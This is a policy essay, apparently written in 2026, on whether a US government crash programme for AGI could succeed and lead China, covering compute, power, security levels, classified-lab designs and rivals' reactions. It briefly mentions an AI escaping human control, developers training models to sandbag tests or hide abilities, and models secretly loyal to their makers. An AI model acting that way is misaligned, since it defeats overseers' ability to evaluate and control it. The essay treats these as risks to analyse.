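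The record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If this continues, a site big enough for Berg and Ho's 7.4 gigawatts will exist in early 2029, and one of 12 gigawatts in the autumn of that year. By then, private companies would be close to a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP anyway. To finish its run in 2027, a national project would have to add capacity much faster than this trend.

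Berg and Ho thought a national project could get enough electricity. Power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build, but they expected government backing to shorten that. Developers already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity across the country in 2027. Berg and Ho argued that the government could concentrate much of this in one region, at a cost of about $8 billion, and use the Defense Production Act to get priority for turbines and other equipment. But data centres were already due to receive a large part of this power, so the project would be taking it from private companies.

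Another option was to expand a site already under construction, such as Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania, and take power from nearby plants. Raising either site to 7.4 gigawatts would use less than 3 percent of the generating capacity in Texas, or 6 percent in Pennsylvania. At 12 gigawatts, the share would be about 6 percent in Texas and 16 percent in Pennsylvania. Texas could probably manage that, but in Pennsylvania the government would have to cut supplies to other customers or bring in a great deal of power from elsewhere.

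The data centre is less of an obstacle. Companies have taken the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in just over four months. The government could also divide the run among several sites. The five largest planned sites should have a combined 9.1 gigawatts by the end of 2028, enough for Berg and Ho's estimate but not for 12 gigawatts. They belong to five companies and are hundreds of miles apart, so the project would need control of all five and very fast links between them.

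### Trial runs and a war over Taiwan

Berg and Ho also warn that developers cannot safely jump to a training run hundreds of times larger than any before it. Developers usually do smaller runs first to learn which settings work and to find faults that appear only at scale. GPT-4.5 took OpenAI more time and much more human effort than expected, perhaps partly for this reason. At fivefold growth a year, a 400-fold increase would take nearly four years, but a national project would try to achieve it in one or two.

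More chips would shorten each training run. A machine with 27 million H100 equivalents could carry out a run ten times the size of Grok 4's in under three days, but its engineers would still need time to study the results, fix what went wrong and decide what to change before the next run. If they skipped those steps and the final run failed, the project could lose 100 days of the country's AI computing power.

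War is the most serious risk to the supply of chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. A conflict over Taiwan is also one of the more likely reasons for the US government to start a national project, as Berg and Ho point out, so it might be most willing to pay for chips when it could not get them.

In that case, the project would depend almost entirely on chips already in the country, and pooling them would matter much more than the budget. China would lose supplies as well. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The American project could then still have more computing power than China even if it missed its 2027 target by years.

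## Whether AGI suits a crash programme

Extra chips and money would bring AGI closer only if a shortage of them is holding developers back. The history of federal research gives some reason to doubt that more money would help. In 2008 dollars, the Manhattan Project spent an average of about $4 billion a year. From 1975 to 1980, after the first oil crisis, the government spent about $7 billion a year on energy research, the same as Apollo's average. Yet the Congressional Research Service says the energy programme is generally regarded as less successful than the Manhattan Project and Apollo.

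Energy research took a much smaller share of GDP than the bomb had, so the country made less of a sacrifice for it. But the energy programme's annual budget was larger after inflation, so it could buy more equipment and labour. One well-known venture, the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, backed large projects that industry thought too risky to build alone. It closed in 1986, after oil prices had fallen and the Reagan administration had withheld its support.

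Deborah Stine compared the bomb project and Apollo with energy research and pointed to three things that energy research lacked: an alarming military threat, a single clear goal, and the government as the customer. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) draws different lessons, about talent and steady research funding. The bomb project did depend on talent, but its funding rose from $6,000 in early 1940 to a peak in 1944 and then fell quickly.

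### Threat, goal and customer

AGI passes Stine's threat test in Washington. When a reporter asked in September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down, President Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). The test concerns what leaders believe, even if they are wrong, as American leaders were about the German bomb.

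Companies that gain from this belief have helped to spread it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. The day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which sells to the Pentagon, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America "Must Win the AI War". A commercial motive does not make a warning false, but it is a reason to look for other evidence. The United States is far ahead in private AI investment, which *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* puts at $285.9 billion by 2025, more than 23 times China's, though this leaves out what the Chinese state spends.

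Groves also had no American competitor. Ferguson (2026), in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, describes two AI races, one between the United States and China and one among about five American companies. Some of the urgency at the labs therefore comes from domestic rivals and would continue even if China dropped out.

In his essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Wellerstein sets a higher bar than Stine. He argues that only an existential threat, on the scale of a feared Nazi atomic bomb, would justify another Manhattan Project with all its faults. By that standard, advocates would have to show that a Chinese AGI could threaten the survival of the United States, not just that China might lead in AI.

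AGI is a less clear goal than the atomic bomb was. In July 1945, everyone at the test in New Mexico could see that the bomb worked. No single event would settle whether a company had built AGI, and the commission's definition contains two different standards. Officials would have to write a test into the contract, which would give the company a reason to train its model to pass it.

Precise targets do not help much if there are many of them. The energy bill that the House voted down in 2009 had seven, including a solar plant of at least 300 megawatts that generated power for 10 cents a kilowatt-hour or less, and a process to keep radioactive waste harmless for 5,000 years. Stine added that energy research had to serve aims that could conflict, such as commercial success and environmental protection. David Sacks, who coordinated the administration's 2025 AI plan, said the United States had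 to win the race to remain the leading economic and military power. Those two aims could also conflict, because a military programme would keep its best model away from foreigners and an economic one would try to sell it to them.

A government can make a vague goal specific, however. NASA listed five aims for Apollo, including scientific exploration and preeminence in space, but people remember it for landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home. A president could choose one very demanding task for AI. The project would then have a clear endpoint, though a system that completed the task might not be general.

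AGI fails the customer test because the government is a minor buyer of AI, whereas it was the only buyer of atomic bombs and Moon landings. According to Transformer, the Defense Department requested about $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, less than 1 percent of what the four largest hyperscalers invested that year. In energy, private buyers decided whether a new technology succeeded, so officials risked backing products that nobody wanted. Businesses already pay for AI, so the government may instead end up financing what companies would have built anyway.

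### When a sprint can work

A programme can pass all three tests and still fail because the science is not ready. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) think that if the US government had spent 0.4, 4 or even 40 percent of GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably not have had a bomb by 1935. Nobody had discovered fission yet, so the government would not have known what to buy. By 1942, officials could pay separate teams to work on enrichment, metallurgy and other known problems.

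Levin and Maas call the stage at which more money is enough to finish the job a "runway", and they call a crash programme at that stage a sprint. The runway begins when a problem has enough "surface area", their term for how easily researchers can divide it and work on the parts at the same time. Suppose the remaining work consists of eight years of engineering, which ten times as many teams could do ten times as fast, and two years of discoveries that each depend on the last. A tenfold budget would cut the total from ten years to 2.8. If eight of the ten years were discoveries, the same budget would cut the total only to 8.2 years.

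In 2020 Levin and Maas thought AI research was probably still approaching the runway, but they saw two other possibilities. Existing methods might need only more data and computing power, in which case the runway had already begun. Or a single cheap discovery might suddenly turn existing machines into AGI, without any runway. They thought this last outcome would be surprising, because comparable efforts such as the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the Human Genome Project had all needed large-scale engineering. That sample is biased, though, because a problem solved by one cheap discovery never becomes a large project.

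The US government has already started one crash programme for AGI too early. From 1983 to 1993, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative, in pursuit of what people would now call AGI. According to Levin and Maas, DARPA had only a primitive understanding of what AGI would require. They add that even if nine out of ten crash programmes start too early, the tenth could still succeed.

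### Six signs, and how many hold in 2026

To avoid such mistakes, Levin and Maas propose six signs that the runway has begun. Two concern money, and both are much stronger now than when they wrote. One is that progress depends heavily on equipment, which a budget can buy. The other is that well-informed organisations behave as though a larger budget would help. In 2020 no AI lab had secured a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion. Levin and Maas took this as evidence that nobody could make a convincing case for a sprint. Four companies together now invest more than $700 billion a year, much of it in AI.

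But heavy investment does not necessarily mean that AGI is near. A company may build data centres to meet demand for its existing products, even if it doubts that AGI is close. Investors can also all make the same mistake. Storm, in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, argues that the data-centre boom is a bubble and that its end will be expensive for society. If he is right, the spending reflects investors' confidence and is weak evidence of how near AGI is.

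Another sign is a reliable production function, a formula that relates inputs such as data and computing power to results. Language models have had a partial one since 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, whom Levin and Maas cite, found that a model's prediction error is roughly proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the size of the training run in FLOP. A tenfold increase in C reduces the error by 11 percent. Berg and Ho imagined a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times the size of Grok 4's. If the formula held at that scale, the error would be 26 percent lower than Grok 4's.

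An official could use such a formula to plan a training run, but not to estimate how much AGI would cost. The formula predicts a model's error in predicting the next piece of text. Nobody knows how low that error must fall before a model can match people at every cognitive task, or whether lower error alone would be enough.

Levin and Maas also look for quick feedback and for several approaches that teams can try in parallel. Feedback is quick in programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer within seconds. It is slower for work such as managing a factory for a year, which a true AGI would also have to do well. Labs can run many experiments at once, but all the leading ones train large neural networks on vast amounts of data. Groves's ways of making bomb fuel relied on different physics, so one could fail while the others still worked. If large neural networks have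 a basic limitation, it will affect every leading lab.

The first sign that Levin and Maas list, a set of sub-problems whose solutions would add up to AGI, is the weakest. Researchers can name abilities that current models lack, such as learning reliably from experience over months, but they disagree about whether the list is complete and which gaps need new ideas rather than more computing power. Without a complete list, the director of a crash programme could buy chips and hire people but could not tell how much work was left.

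Private spending has also made one of Levin and Maas's assumptions out of date. They expected a sprint to cost ten to a hundred times as much as existing projects, more than any company could afford. In 2020 the Manhattan Project's 0.4 percent of GDP came to about $80 billion a year, which fitted that description. Today the same share is about $126 billion, slightly less than Meta alone will invest in 2026. To spend ten times as much as Meta, the low end of their range, a government would need $1.4 trillion, or 4.4 percent of GDP, which is about eleven times the Manhattan Project's peak share.

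### What the bomb comparison leaves out

Several critics think the Manhattan Project comparison misleads people about who controls AI. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the two "polar opposites" because the government started and oversaw the bomb project and understood the science involved. The article is right about control but overstates the government's initiative and understanding, since refugee physicists had to press it to act and nobody knew at first which way of making the bomb's fuel would work.

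The economic historian Adam Tooze puts more emphasis on money. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) quotes his own Financial Times column, in which he blames "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" for driving today's dangerous technologies. In the column's Arabic edition, *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, Tooze (2026) describes the Manhattan Project as a model of state industrial policy run by experts. He argues that AI came out of the commercial logic of search engines and advertising, after much American research had moved from public to private budgets.

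Who pays for AI affects whether anyone could stop its development, but not whether more computing power would produce AGI. Tooze repeats a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Ending the AI boom might well cause one, so investors would press a government that joined the boom to continue. Public ownership would not entirely remove the difficulty of stopping, since the bomb project had no shareholders and still continued after Germany's defeat.

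Tooze also objects that such comparisons console people, because they already know how the history turned out. He notes that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities, but that nuclear weapons did not endanger humanity as a whole until the hydrogen bomb arrived in the 1950s. A crash programme for AGI might not allow for that delay, because the first superintelligent system could be as dangerous as any later one if it escaped human control.

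Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, writes that the nuclear comparison has won out over at least fifty others. She finds it useful in one respect, because it draws attention to how much power one person can hold. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But a nuclear weapon does damage when a government uses it, whereas a released model does damage when some of its many users turn it to malicious ends, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. She quotes two experts who write that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the public release of such a capability.

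This difference matters for the customer test. Groves delivered the bomb to one buyer, who kept it. If a crash programme let its contractors sell AGI to the public, the government would be paying to speed up the release that worries Gibbons. A sprint would shorten the time the government has to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which Gibbons wants to extend.

Wellerstein's account of 1945 supports her concern. The secretary of war did not appoint a committee on postwar questions until May 1945, two months before the first test. The United States came out of the war with no coherent policy on atomic energy. Many officials assumed that the American monopoly would last, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Wellerstein suggests the Human Genome Project as an alternative model for cooperation between government laboratories, universities and companies. It took 13 years and cost the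 equivalent of about $400 million a year, by Levin and Maas's figures, so that model would suit long-term research better than a race.

### The case for the analogy

A crash programme can start without a complete roadmap. The Manhattan Project solved a major scientific problem that it had not planned for when it began. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos found that the plutonium from their reactors would not work in the simple gun-type bomb they had planned, because it would start to react too early. They had to develop a much harder design, which used explosives to crush the plutonium from all sides, and they tested it successfully about a year later.

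Advocates can argue that AI is further along than nuclear physics was in 1932, and perhaps closer to where it stood in 1942. Models improved as training runs grew, so labs could plan a better model by ordering more chips, much as an engineer plans a larger plant. But by July 2026 newer models had surpassed Grok 4, although no training run larger than Grok 4's was known. Better data and training methods probably explain part of the improvement. The case for a sprint may still hold, because finding better methods also takes a great deal of computing power.

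Governments might also want AGI for defence even if it never repaid private investors. They already spend heavily on smaller military advantages. Levin and Maas cite the F-35 fighter, which the United States expected to cost about $16 billion a year over 60 years. They also warn that a government that believes it can sprint to AGI will assume its rivals can too, and may start at once to avoid being second. The scientists who built the bomb gave reasons like these for continuing, and Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, finds their reasons "eerily similar" to arguments AI developers make today.

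Fear of a rival explains why a government might start a crash programme, but the programme could still be premature. The defence argument is more convincing for particular military systems than for AGI. For example, the Pentagon could pay for an AI system that finds and repairs security flaws in the Pentagon's own software. Officials could measure whether it worked, and the government would be the customer. Anyone who wants to spend the money on AGI instead has to explain why a general system would serve national defence better than several specialised ones, and why AGI is near enough for a crash programme to achieve.

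## Whether a classified government project could lead

When the Army took charge of the atomic bomb project in 1942, no American company was trying to build a bomb, and the Army would control the plants that made all the country's bomb fuel. A government AI project would start behind several companies, which own or rent the chips, employ the researchers and use methods they have not published.

In a classified project, only people with government security clearance may see the methods and results. Advocates want such a project to lead, meaning that its best model would be months or years ahead of its nearest rival's. But a lead over American companies is different from a lead over China, because the government could get ahead of the companies by absorbing them or taking their chips and still be no further ahead of China than the companies already were.

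### What a project could hide

The government could try to hide the project's existence, its methods or its trained models. Hiding its existence would be close to impossible, since satellite images already reveal the largest data centres and a national project might need a much larger one. The disappearance of researchers from public life could also reveal the project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) suggests that governments track whether AI experts in other countries have disappeared from public view or stopped publishing, and China could track American researchers in the same way.

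A trained model is easier to hide. Its weights fill a very large file, which a lab can keep on a few guarded machines. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) suggests that labs facing foreign intelligence agencies use hardware that limits how fast data can leave those machines. At a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, a thief who took over the whole connection would need 231 days to copy 2 terabytes of weights. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would not work and would get in the way of legitimate users.

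Methods are much harder to protect. The same connection could send a 50-kilobyte description of a new training technique in half a second, and an engineer could remember the technique.

However, a thief gains more immediately from stealing a model's weights than from stealing the methods used to train it. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per 750 words. Someone who steals only the methods still needs enough chips to train a model, much as the Soviet Union still had to make its own bomb fuel after its spies obtained American secrets.

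AI companies already disclose little about their recent training runs, and they can use a new model internally before releasing it. Classification would add criminal penalties for leaks and would let officials decide who may know what. It would also make it harder for outsiders to check whether the models were safe.

### The security case

The best argument for involving the government comes from two RAND studies. For the 2024 study, researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and defined five levels of protection for model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the levels to methods. Each level adds new measures to those of the level below.

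| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of protection for weights | Examples of protection for methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls and strong sign-in | Nearly the same |
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers | Researchers share sensitive work only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Staff reach the weights only through restricted software | Formal compartments; no personal devices for research |
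| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers of security | Strict travel rules; searches on leaving; no AI coding assistants that run elsewhere |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers | Cleared staff; housing on site; nobody in more than one top compartment |

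RAND concluded in mid-2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. A lab that allows this does not meet even level 2.

The experts disagreed most about the highest levels. A few thought the measures for level 3 would stop any attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. If the latter are right, a government project could not protect its weights either, although it might make theft slower and more expensive.

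Level 5 also conflicts with selling a model. RAND would keep the weights on a network with no outside connection except when the model is serving users, and it called for more research on how to serve users securely at that level. At the example limit of 100 kilobytes a second, the connection could carry about 17,000 words of text a second, enough for 1.4 million people who each read 1,000 words a day. A popular chatbot has many times more users. Its owner would have to raise the limit or run copies at more sites, and either would make the weights easier to steal.

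The 2026 study indicates how much stolen methods could help a rival. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the compute a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that stole fourteen and a half months of a lab's discoveries would need 3.5 times less compute for the same performance. Merging the five leading American labs would raise OpenAI's computing power by the same factor, so one serious leak could cancel the main benefit of the merger. The rival would gain less if its own researchers had already made some of the same discoveries, as competing teams often do.

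Protecting methods changes how researchers live and work. At level 4, they would have to report certain personal relationships and have their publications and social media use reviewed. At level 5, they could not work remotely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts on both sides considered such rules burdensome but disagreed about whether a lab's methods were valuable enough to justify them.

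A lab can protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an organisation that protects its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2. The finished model would be hard to steal and researchers could talk to each other fairly freely, but the organisation would accept that some of their ideas would leak.

### A new state laboratory

The government could set up its own secret laboratory and leave the companies alone. Even with $244 billion of chips, it would start about a year behind OpenAI on compute.

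Constructing secure buildings would add to the delay. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that the isolated sites needed for level 5 require specialised construction and strict accreditation, which can take years. If construction took two years and the companies' largest training runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year, those runs would be 16 to 25 times bigger when the laboratory opened than when the government approved it.

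The government could reduce the gap by taking the companies' chips. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse writes that the Defense Production Act might let the president control the chip supply tightly enough to stop anyone outside the project from training a frontier model. She adds that people dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Taking the chips would put the state laboratory ahead of American companies mainly by stopping their work. The country's lead over China would probably shrink, because the most experienced teams would have no chips to train on while a new team learned the work.

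Recruiting those teams would be difficult because a researcher who left a company for a government salary might give up shares that were rising quickly. If investors accept the valuation OpenAI sought in September 2026, OpenAI shares worth $1 million in March would be worth about $1.6 million six months later. Some researchers would still come. Barnett and Scher list patriotism and extra computing power among the reasons AI developers might join a national project.

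Security vetting would slow hiring further. If officials could clear 50 researchers a month, clearing a staff of 1,000 would take 20 months. If they cleared only US citizens, the laboratory would also lose every foreign researcher who could not become a citizen. Such a rule would be at odds with the history of the bomb project, which refugee physicists helped start. It would also work against using immigration to bring more AI talent to the United States, an idea that Barnett and Scher raise.

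A classified government laboratory would have no customers, so taxpayers would pay for everything. It would also learn less about its models' faults. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a safety technique can work in training and then fail in situations that training did not cover. A few thousand officials with clearance would produce far fewer of those situations than the millions of people who use commercial models.

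A classified government laboratory is the least likely of the possible designs to produce the best general model, but it could still build a particular military system that companies have no reason to make.

### Merging the labs under classification

A merger would give the project the companies' chips, staff and methods from the first day. The project could then lose time moving people to secure sites, getting them security clearances, and making software from rival companies work together. Pooling the five labs' chips would gain 9 to 11 months over the leading company continuing alone, so stopping all training for that long would cancel the gain.

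A permanent slowdown could do more damage than a single interruption. If the merged project started ten months ahead of its rival but security rules held it to three quarters of the rival's speed, the rival would catch up after 40 months. At half the rival's speed, the project would lose its lead after 20 months.

Nobody has measured how much classification would slow AI research, but there are reasons to expect a large effect. AI researchers often need to combine findings from several areas. A team that changes the training data, for example, may need to know how another team has changed the model before it can explain an odd result. The level 5 rule against working in more than one top compartment would make this difficult, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it a particular challenge for AI.

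*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* gives the most detailed design for a merged project. Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make such a project less dangerous, without arguing for or against having one. Under her plan, Congress would set up a civilian board of technical experts with the legal power to block the training or use of a model. At four points, the researchers would have to convince a supermajority of the board that it was safe to proceed: before the main training run, after it, before using the model inside the project, and before giving it access to more systems or data.

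Any member of the technical staff could also stop a training run. A senior colleague on duty would carry out the order, and whoever gave it might have to submit a written justification within the hour. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would decide whether to resume. Hastings-Woodhouse takes the idea partly from Toyota, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line.

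The main safety advantage of a merged project is that it could apply these rules without worrying that an American competitor would ignore them. But Hastings-Woodhouse expects that the project would have to pause, because researchers do not yet know how to show that a much more advanced model is safe. She acknowledges that following her plan would delay AGI. The project could follow the rules and stay ahead if its lead were long, but with a lead of only a few months it would have to choose.

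The board would also be hard to staff. Its members should understand the risks of frontier models and be independent of the project, but many of the people who know most about these models would already work for it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from the government's AI testing centre and nonprofit research groups.

The project could keep some income and user feedback by sharing the work with private companies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests limiting a central project to basic training and safety tests. Several private companies could then adapt models close to its best ones and sell access to them. The weights could stay on the project's machines, but those machines would need an outside connection, so the models on sale could not have level 5 protection.

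Forethought, a research organisation, thinks a single AGI project is probably a bad idea overall, mainly because it would give too few people too much power, though it stresses that it is very unsure. Competing companies have the skill to notice if a rival's model is unsafe or secretly loyal to its makers, and a reason to say so. A single project would have no competitor to do this. The government could write checks and balances into the project's rules but later remove them, whereas a company that stops offering a good product loses customers to its competitors.

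This objection is stronger for a classified project than for an open one. Journalists, academics and most members of Congress could not examine its models, and an employee who disclosed a problem might be committing a crime. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving staff a formal channel for disagreement and letting them stay anonymous by going through a representative. That would help only if those receiving complaints were willing to act on them.

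### Guarding private labs

The government could also leave the companies independent and help each one guard its most advanced models, for example by helping to build isolated sites. The companies would lose little time because they would keep their chips, most of their staff, their customers and their usual ways of working.

A company could sell its ordinary models from connected data centres and keep its strongest new model at an isolated site until testing was complete. This would protect only unreleased models, and the company would lose some revenue by waiting. But most of its staff would not need clearance. Even at level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues require staff with clearance or an equivalent check only for particular methods.

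Companies could accept these restrictions more easily if the government imposed them on every frontier lab. If one lab alone searched its researchers and restricted their travel, some would move to a competitor. Under a common rule, they could avoid the restrictions only by leaving the industry or moving abroad.

Forethought argues that the government could either provide strong security for several companies or require them to arrange it themselves, and that the companies would have a huge financial incentive to comply. It admits that its staff are not security experts. The argument is plausible up to security level 4. At level 5, securing five companies might require the government to pay for five isolated sites and inspect five supply chains, and the least secure company could still have its model weights stolen.

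A single project would reduce the risks that depend on the number of separate security systems, but Forethought points out that other risks depend on the total number of people and buildings. If a merged project hired many more people than the five labs had employed together, it could be easier to infiltrate than they had been. It would also be a more attractive target. Forethought therefore thinks a merger is more likely to keep model weights from terrorists and weaker states than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have even more reason to try.

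The largest weakness of guarded private labs is that they would keep racing each other, and the government could not combine their chips. Regulation could make the race less dangerous by applying the same safety tests to every lab, but a training run larger than any one company could manage would still require a merger or an agreement to share chips.

Guarding the labs seems the best of the three designs for keeping a lead over China, unless pooling chips turns out to matter a great deal. It gives up the gain from pooling but avoids most of the lost time. It would not give the government control of AGI, which some advocates want for reasons mostly unrelated to speed.

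### How long a lead secrecy could protect

The benefit of secrecy depends on how soon rivals would make the same discoveries. If they would find a new method in six months, keeping it secret gains at most six months. At the rate of improvement in the RAND study, six months of progress is equivalent to having about 1.7 times as much compute. That is a useful gain, but security rules that slowed the lab for several years could easily outweigh it.

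Published work also limits what a classified project could gain. Barnett and Scher write that openly released models and training techniques help other countries catch up. A classified American project could hide its own results but could not stop Chinese or European researchers from publishing theirs.

A short lead could become much more valuable if AI systems begin to do most AI research. If research then moves five times as fast, a lab that reaches that stage three months before its rival will gain 15 months of progress at the old speed in that time. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggesting that a temporary lead could become a lasting one this way. This is the best argument for guarding methods closely, but it applies mainly to the short period when the change happens. Before then, rules that guard methods would also slow the researchers trying to reach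 that stage.

Officials would also have to know how far ahead they were, and secrecy on both sides makes that hard. Barnett and Scher see some signs that American companies are well ahead but warn that the United States could lose its lead. Testing Chinese models cannot reliably show the size of the gap, because a developer can train a model to hide its abilities from anyone without a password or deliberately make it perform badly in tests. The best Chinese models might also be unavailable to outsiders.

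Uncertainty about a rival's progress tends to make a race worse. A DeepSeek model caused alarm in January 2025, but Hastings-Woodhouse cites later analysis suggesting that observers could have predicted its performance from earlier trends. She would therefore separate the people who estimate China's progress from those who build the American AGI, who would have a reason to exaggerate the threat.

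### How rivals would react

Other governments would respond to a national project, perhaps before it had produced anything. Forethought expects that China would speed up and try harder to steal American model weights. China might also merge its labs, perhaps faster than the United States could. In that case, the American project could spend a year reorganising and end up with a smaller lead than it started with.

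China could also try to slow the project, for example by blockading Taiwan, as Forethought suggests. Barnett and Scher warn that rivals could sabotage the project or threaten war. For example, they say Russia could make nuclear threats to stop the United States from letting AI systems rapidly improve themselves. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI development worldwide, so they have reason to emphasize the dangers of a race. But rivals would have a strong motive to interfere if they believed the project would give the United States permanent military superiority.

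In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a theory of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, on this motive. In Barnett and Scher's account, each country can damage the others' AI projects, so none dares to rush ahead. In Hastings-Woodhouse's summary, countries would start with measures such as espionage and cyberattacks and turn to more serious ones if those failed.

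Better security makes a project harder to sabotage, so it can proceed more freely. But rivals who cannot see inside may assume the worst and attack earlier. Barnett and Scher think mutual deterrence would be stable only if security were strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for major powers to follow each other's progress. A level 5 project would fail the second condition if its security worked as intended.

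In a paper in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger of misjudgement comes from a long period in which nobody can tell how close AGI is. She concludes that faster development could make the world more stable by shortening that period. A classified project might shorten it for the Americans who could see the results, but leave Chinese leaders guessing. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, warns that the rush to AGI already leads developers to cut corners. If he is right, going faster to reduce the uncertainty could cause the kind of accident that a longer lead should help to prevent.

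Complete secrecy might in theory prevent a war, because China would not attack a project it did not know about. But the project's data centres would probably reveal to China that the United States was building something large that it did not want to explain.

The project would also need to give up some secrets if it found a serious danger. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that, if the project had to pause for a long time, the government should tell China, offer evidence China could check, and seek an agreement that both countries stop the dangerous work. She would set up a separate team, with lighter security rules, to develop ways of verifying such an agreement. Officials would need to decide in advance what they could reveal, because a dispute about declassification could outlast the project's lead.

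### Conditions for a lead, and which ones money can buy

A classified project could plausibly lead if it started with the companies' researchers and methods, lost little time bringing them in, kept its model weights secure, and did not cause China to speed up as much as the United States did. Its researchers would also need to be able to share ideas freely enough within the project.

Suppose the leading American company is six months ahead of China when the labs merge. Pooling their chips adds 9 to 11 months to that lead, assuming that AI improves in step with the size of training runs. The move delays the project by six months and a safety pause delays it by another four, leaving it five to seven months ahead, about where the company started. If China gains six months by merging its own labs, the project ends up between one month behind and one month ahead.

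The government could improve some of these numbers by paying for isolated buildings, guards and security research, and by matching the researchers' old salaries. It could also buy the companies, though OpenAI alone would cost more than $1 trillion. But it could not make researchers stay if they disliked living under level 5 rules, and losing a few dozen people with rare experience might matter more than losing several billion dollars.

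Early spending would be worth much more than spending in a crisis. Building secure sites and vetting staff take time, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organisations that might one day need the highest protection to start planning now. The government could build one isolated site, clear a few hundred volunteers from the labs, and practise moving a model there while the companies carried on as usual. That would cost far less than a merger and could take months off the transition if a president later ordered one. If the labs remained private, they could still use the site to keep their most dangerous models.

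Money has much less influence on rivals. A larger budget might even strengthen China's response, since a public commitment of hundreds of billions of dollars would be good evidence that the United States meant to race. American officials could offer to share some of the benefits of AGI or invite inspections, but Chinese leaders would have little reason to believe these offers if the project classified its methods and results.

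## Whether the predicted government project has happened

By December 2026 the US government had not started a project to build AGI, though it had gained much more say over the companies trying to build it. Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast such a project by 2027 or 2028, so his prediction could still come true.

### The dates in the forecast

Aschenbrenner gave slightly different dates for the government project. He opened his chapter of *Situational Awareness* with the claim that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project". He later wrote that the mood in Washington would turn sombre "around 26/27 or so" and that the project would be under way "by late 26/27/28", which seems to mean between late 2026 and 2028. On the earliest reading the project should be starting now, and on the latest it has two more years. He also expected AI systems to be rapidly improving AI by 2028 or 2029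 and to reach superintelligence by 2030, but neither date has arrived.

Aschenbrenner's prediction of "some form" of government project could cover many arrangements. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* describes the plan as "the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history", which overstates it, since Aschenbrenner thought a joint venture more likely. But his description includes merged labs, trillions of dollars and a secure site, so a Pentagon contract to use a chatbot would not fulfil the prediction.

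He also expected a frightening demonstration that might set off the project, perhaps an AI system that helped novices make biological weapons or hacked critical systems by itself. He thought the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs was fairly likely to be a major factor too.

He modeled the timing on Covid. In early March 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending of more than 10 percent of GDP. If AI policy changes that abruptly, a lack of preparation in 2026 is only weak evidence about what will happen by 2028, so the forecast is hard to score early.

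Sam Altman's doubts about a government AGI project, which Futurism reported in March 2026, came without a date, so nobody can score them.

### What became of the commission's recommendation

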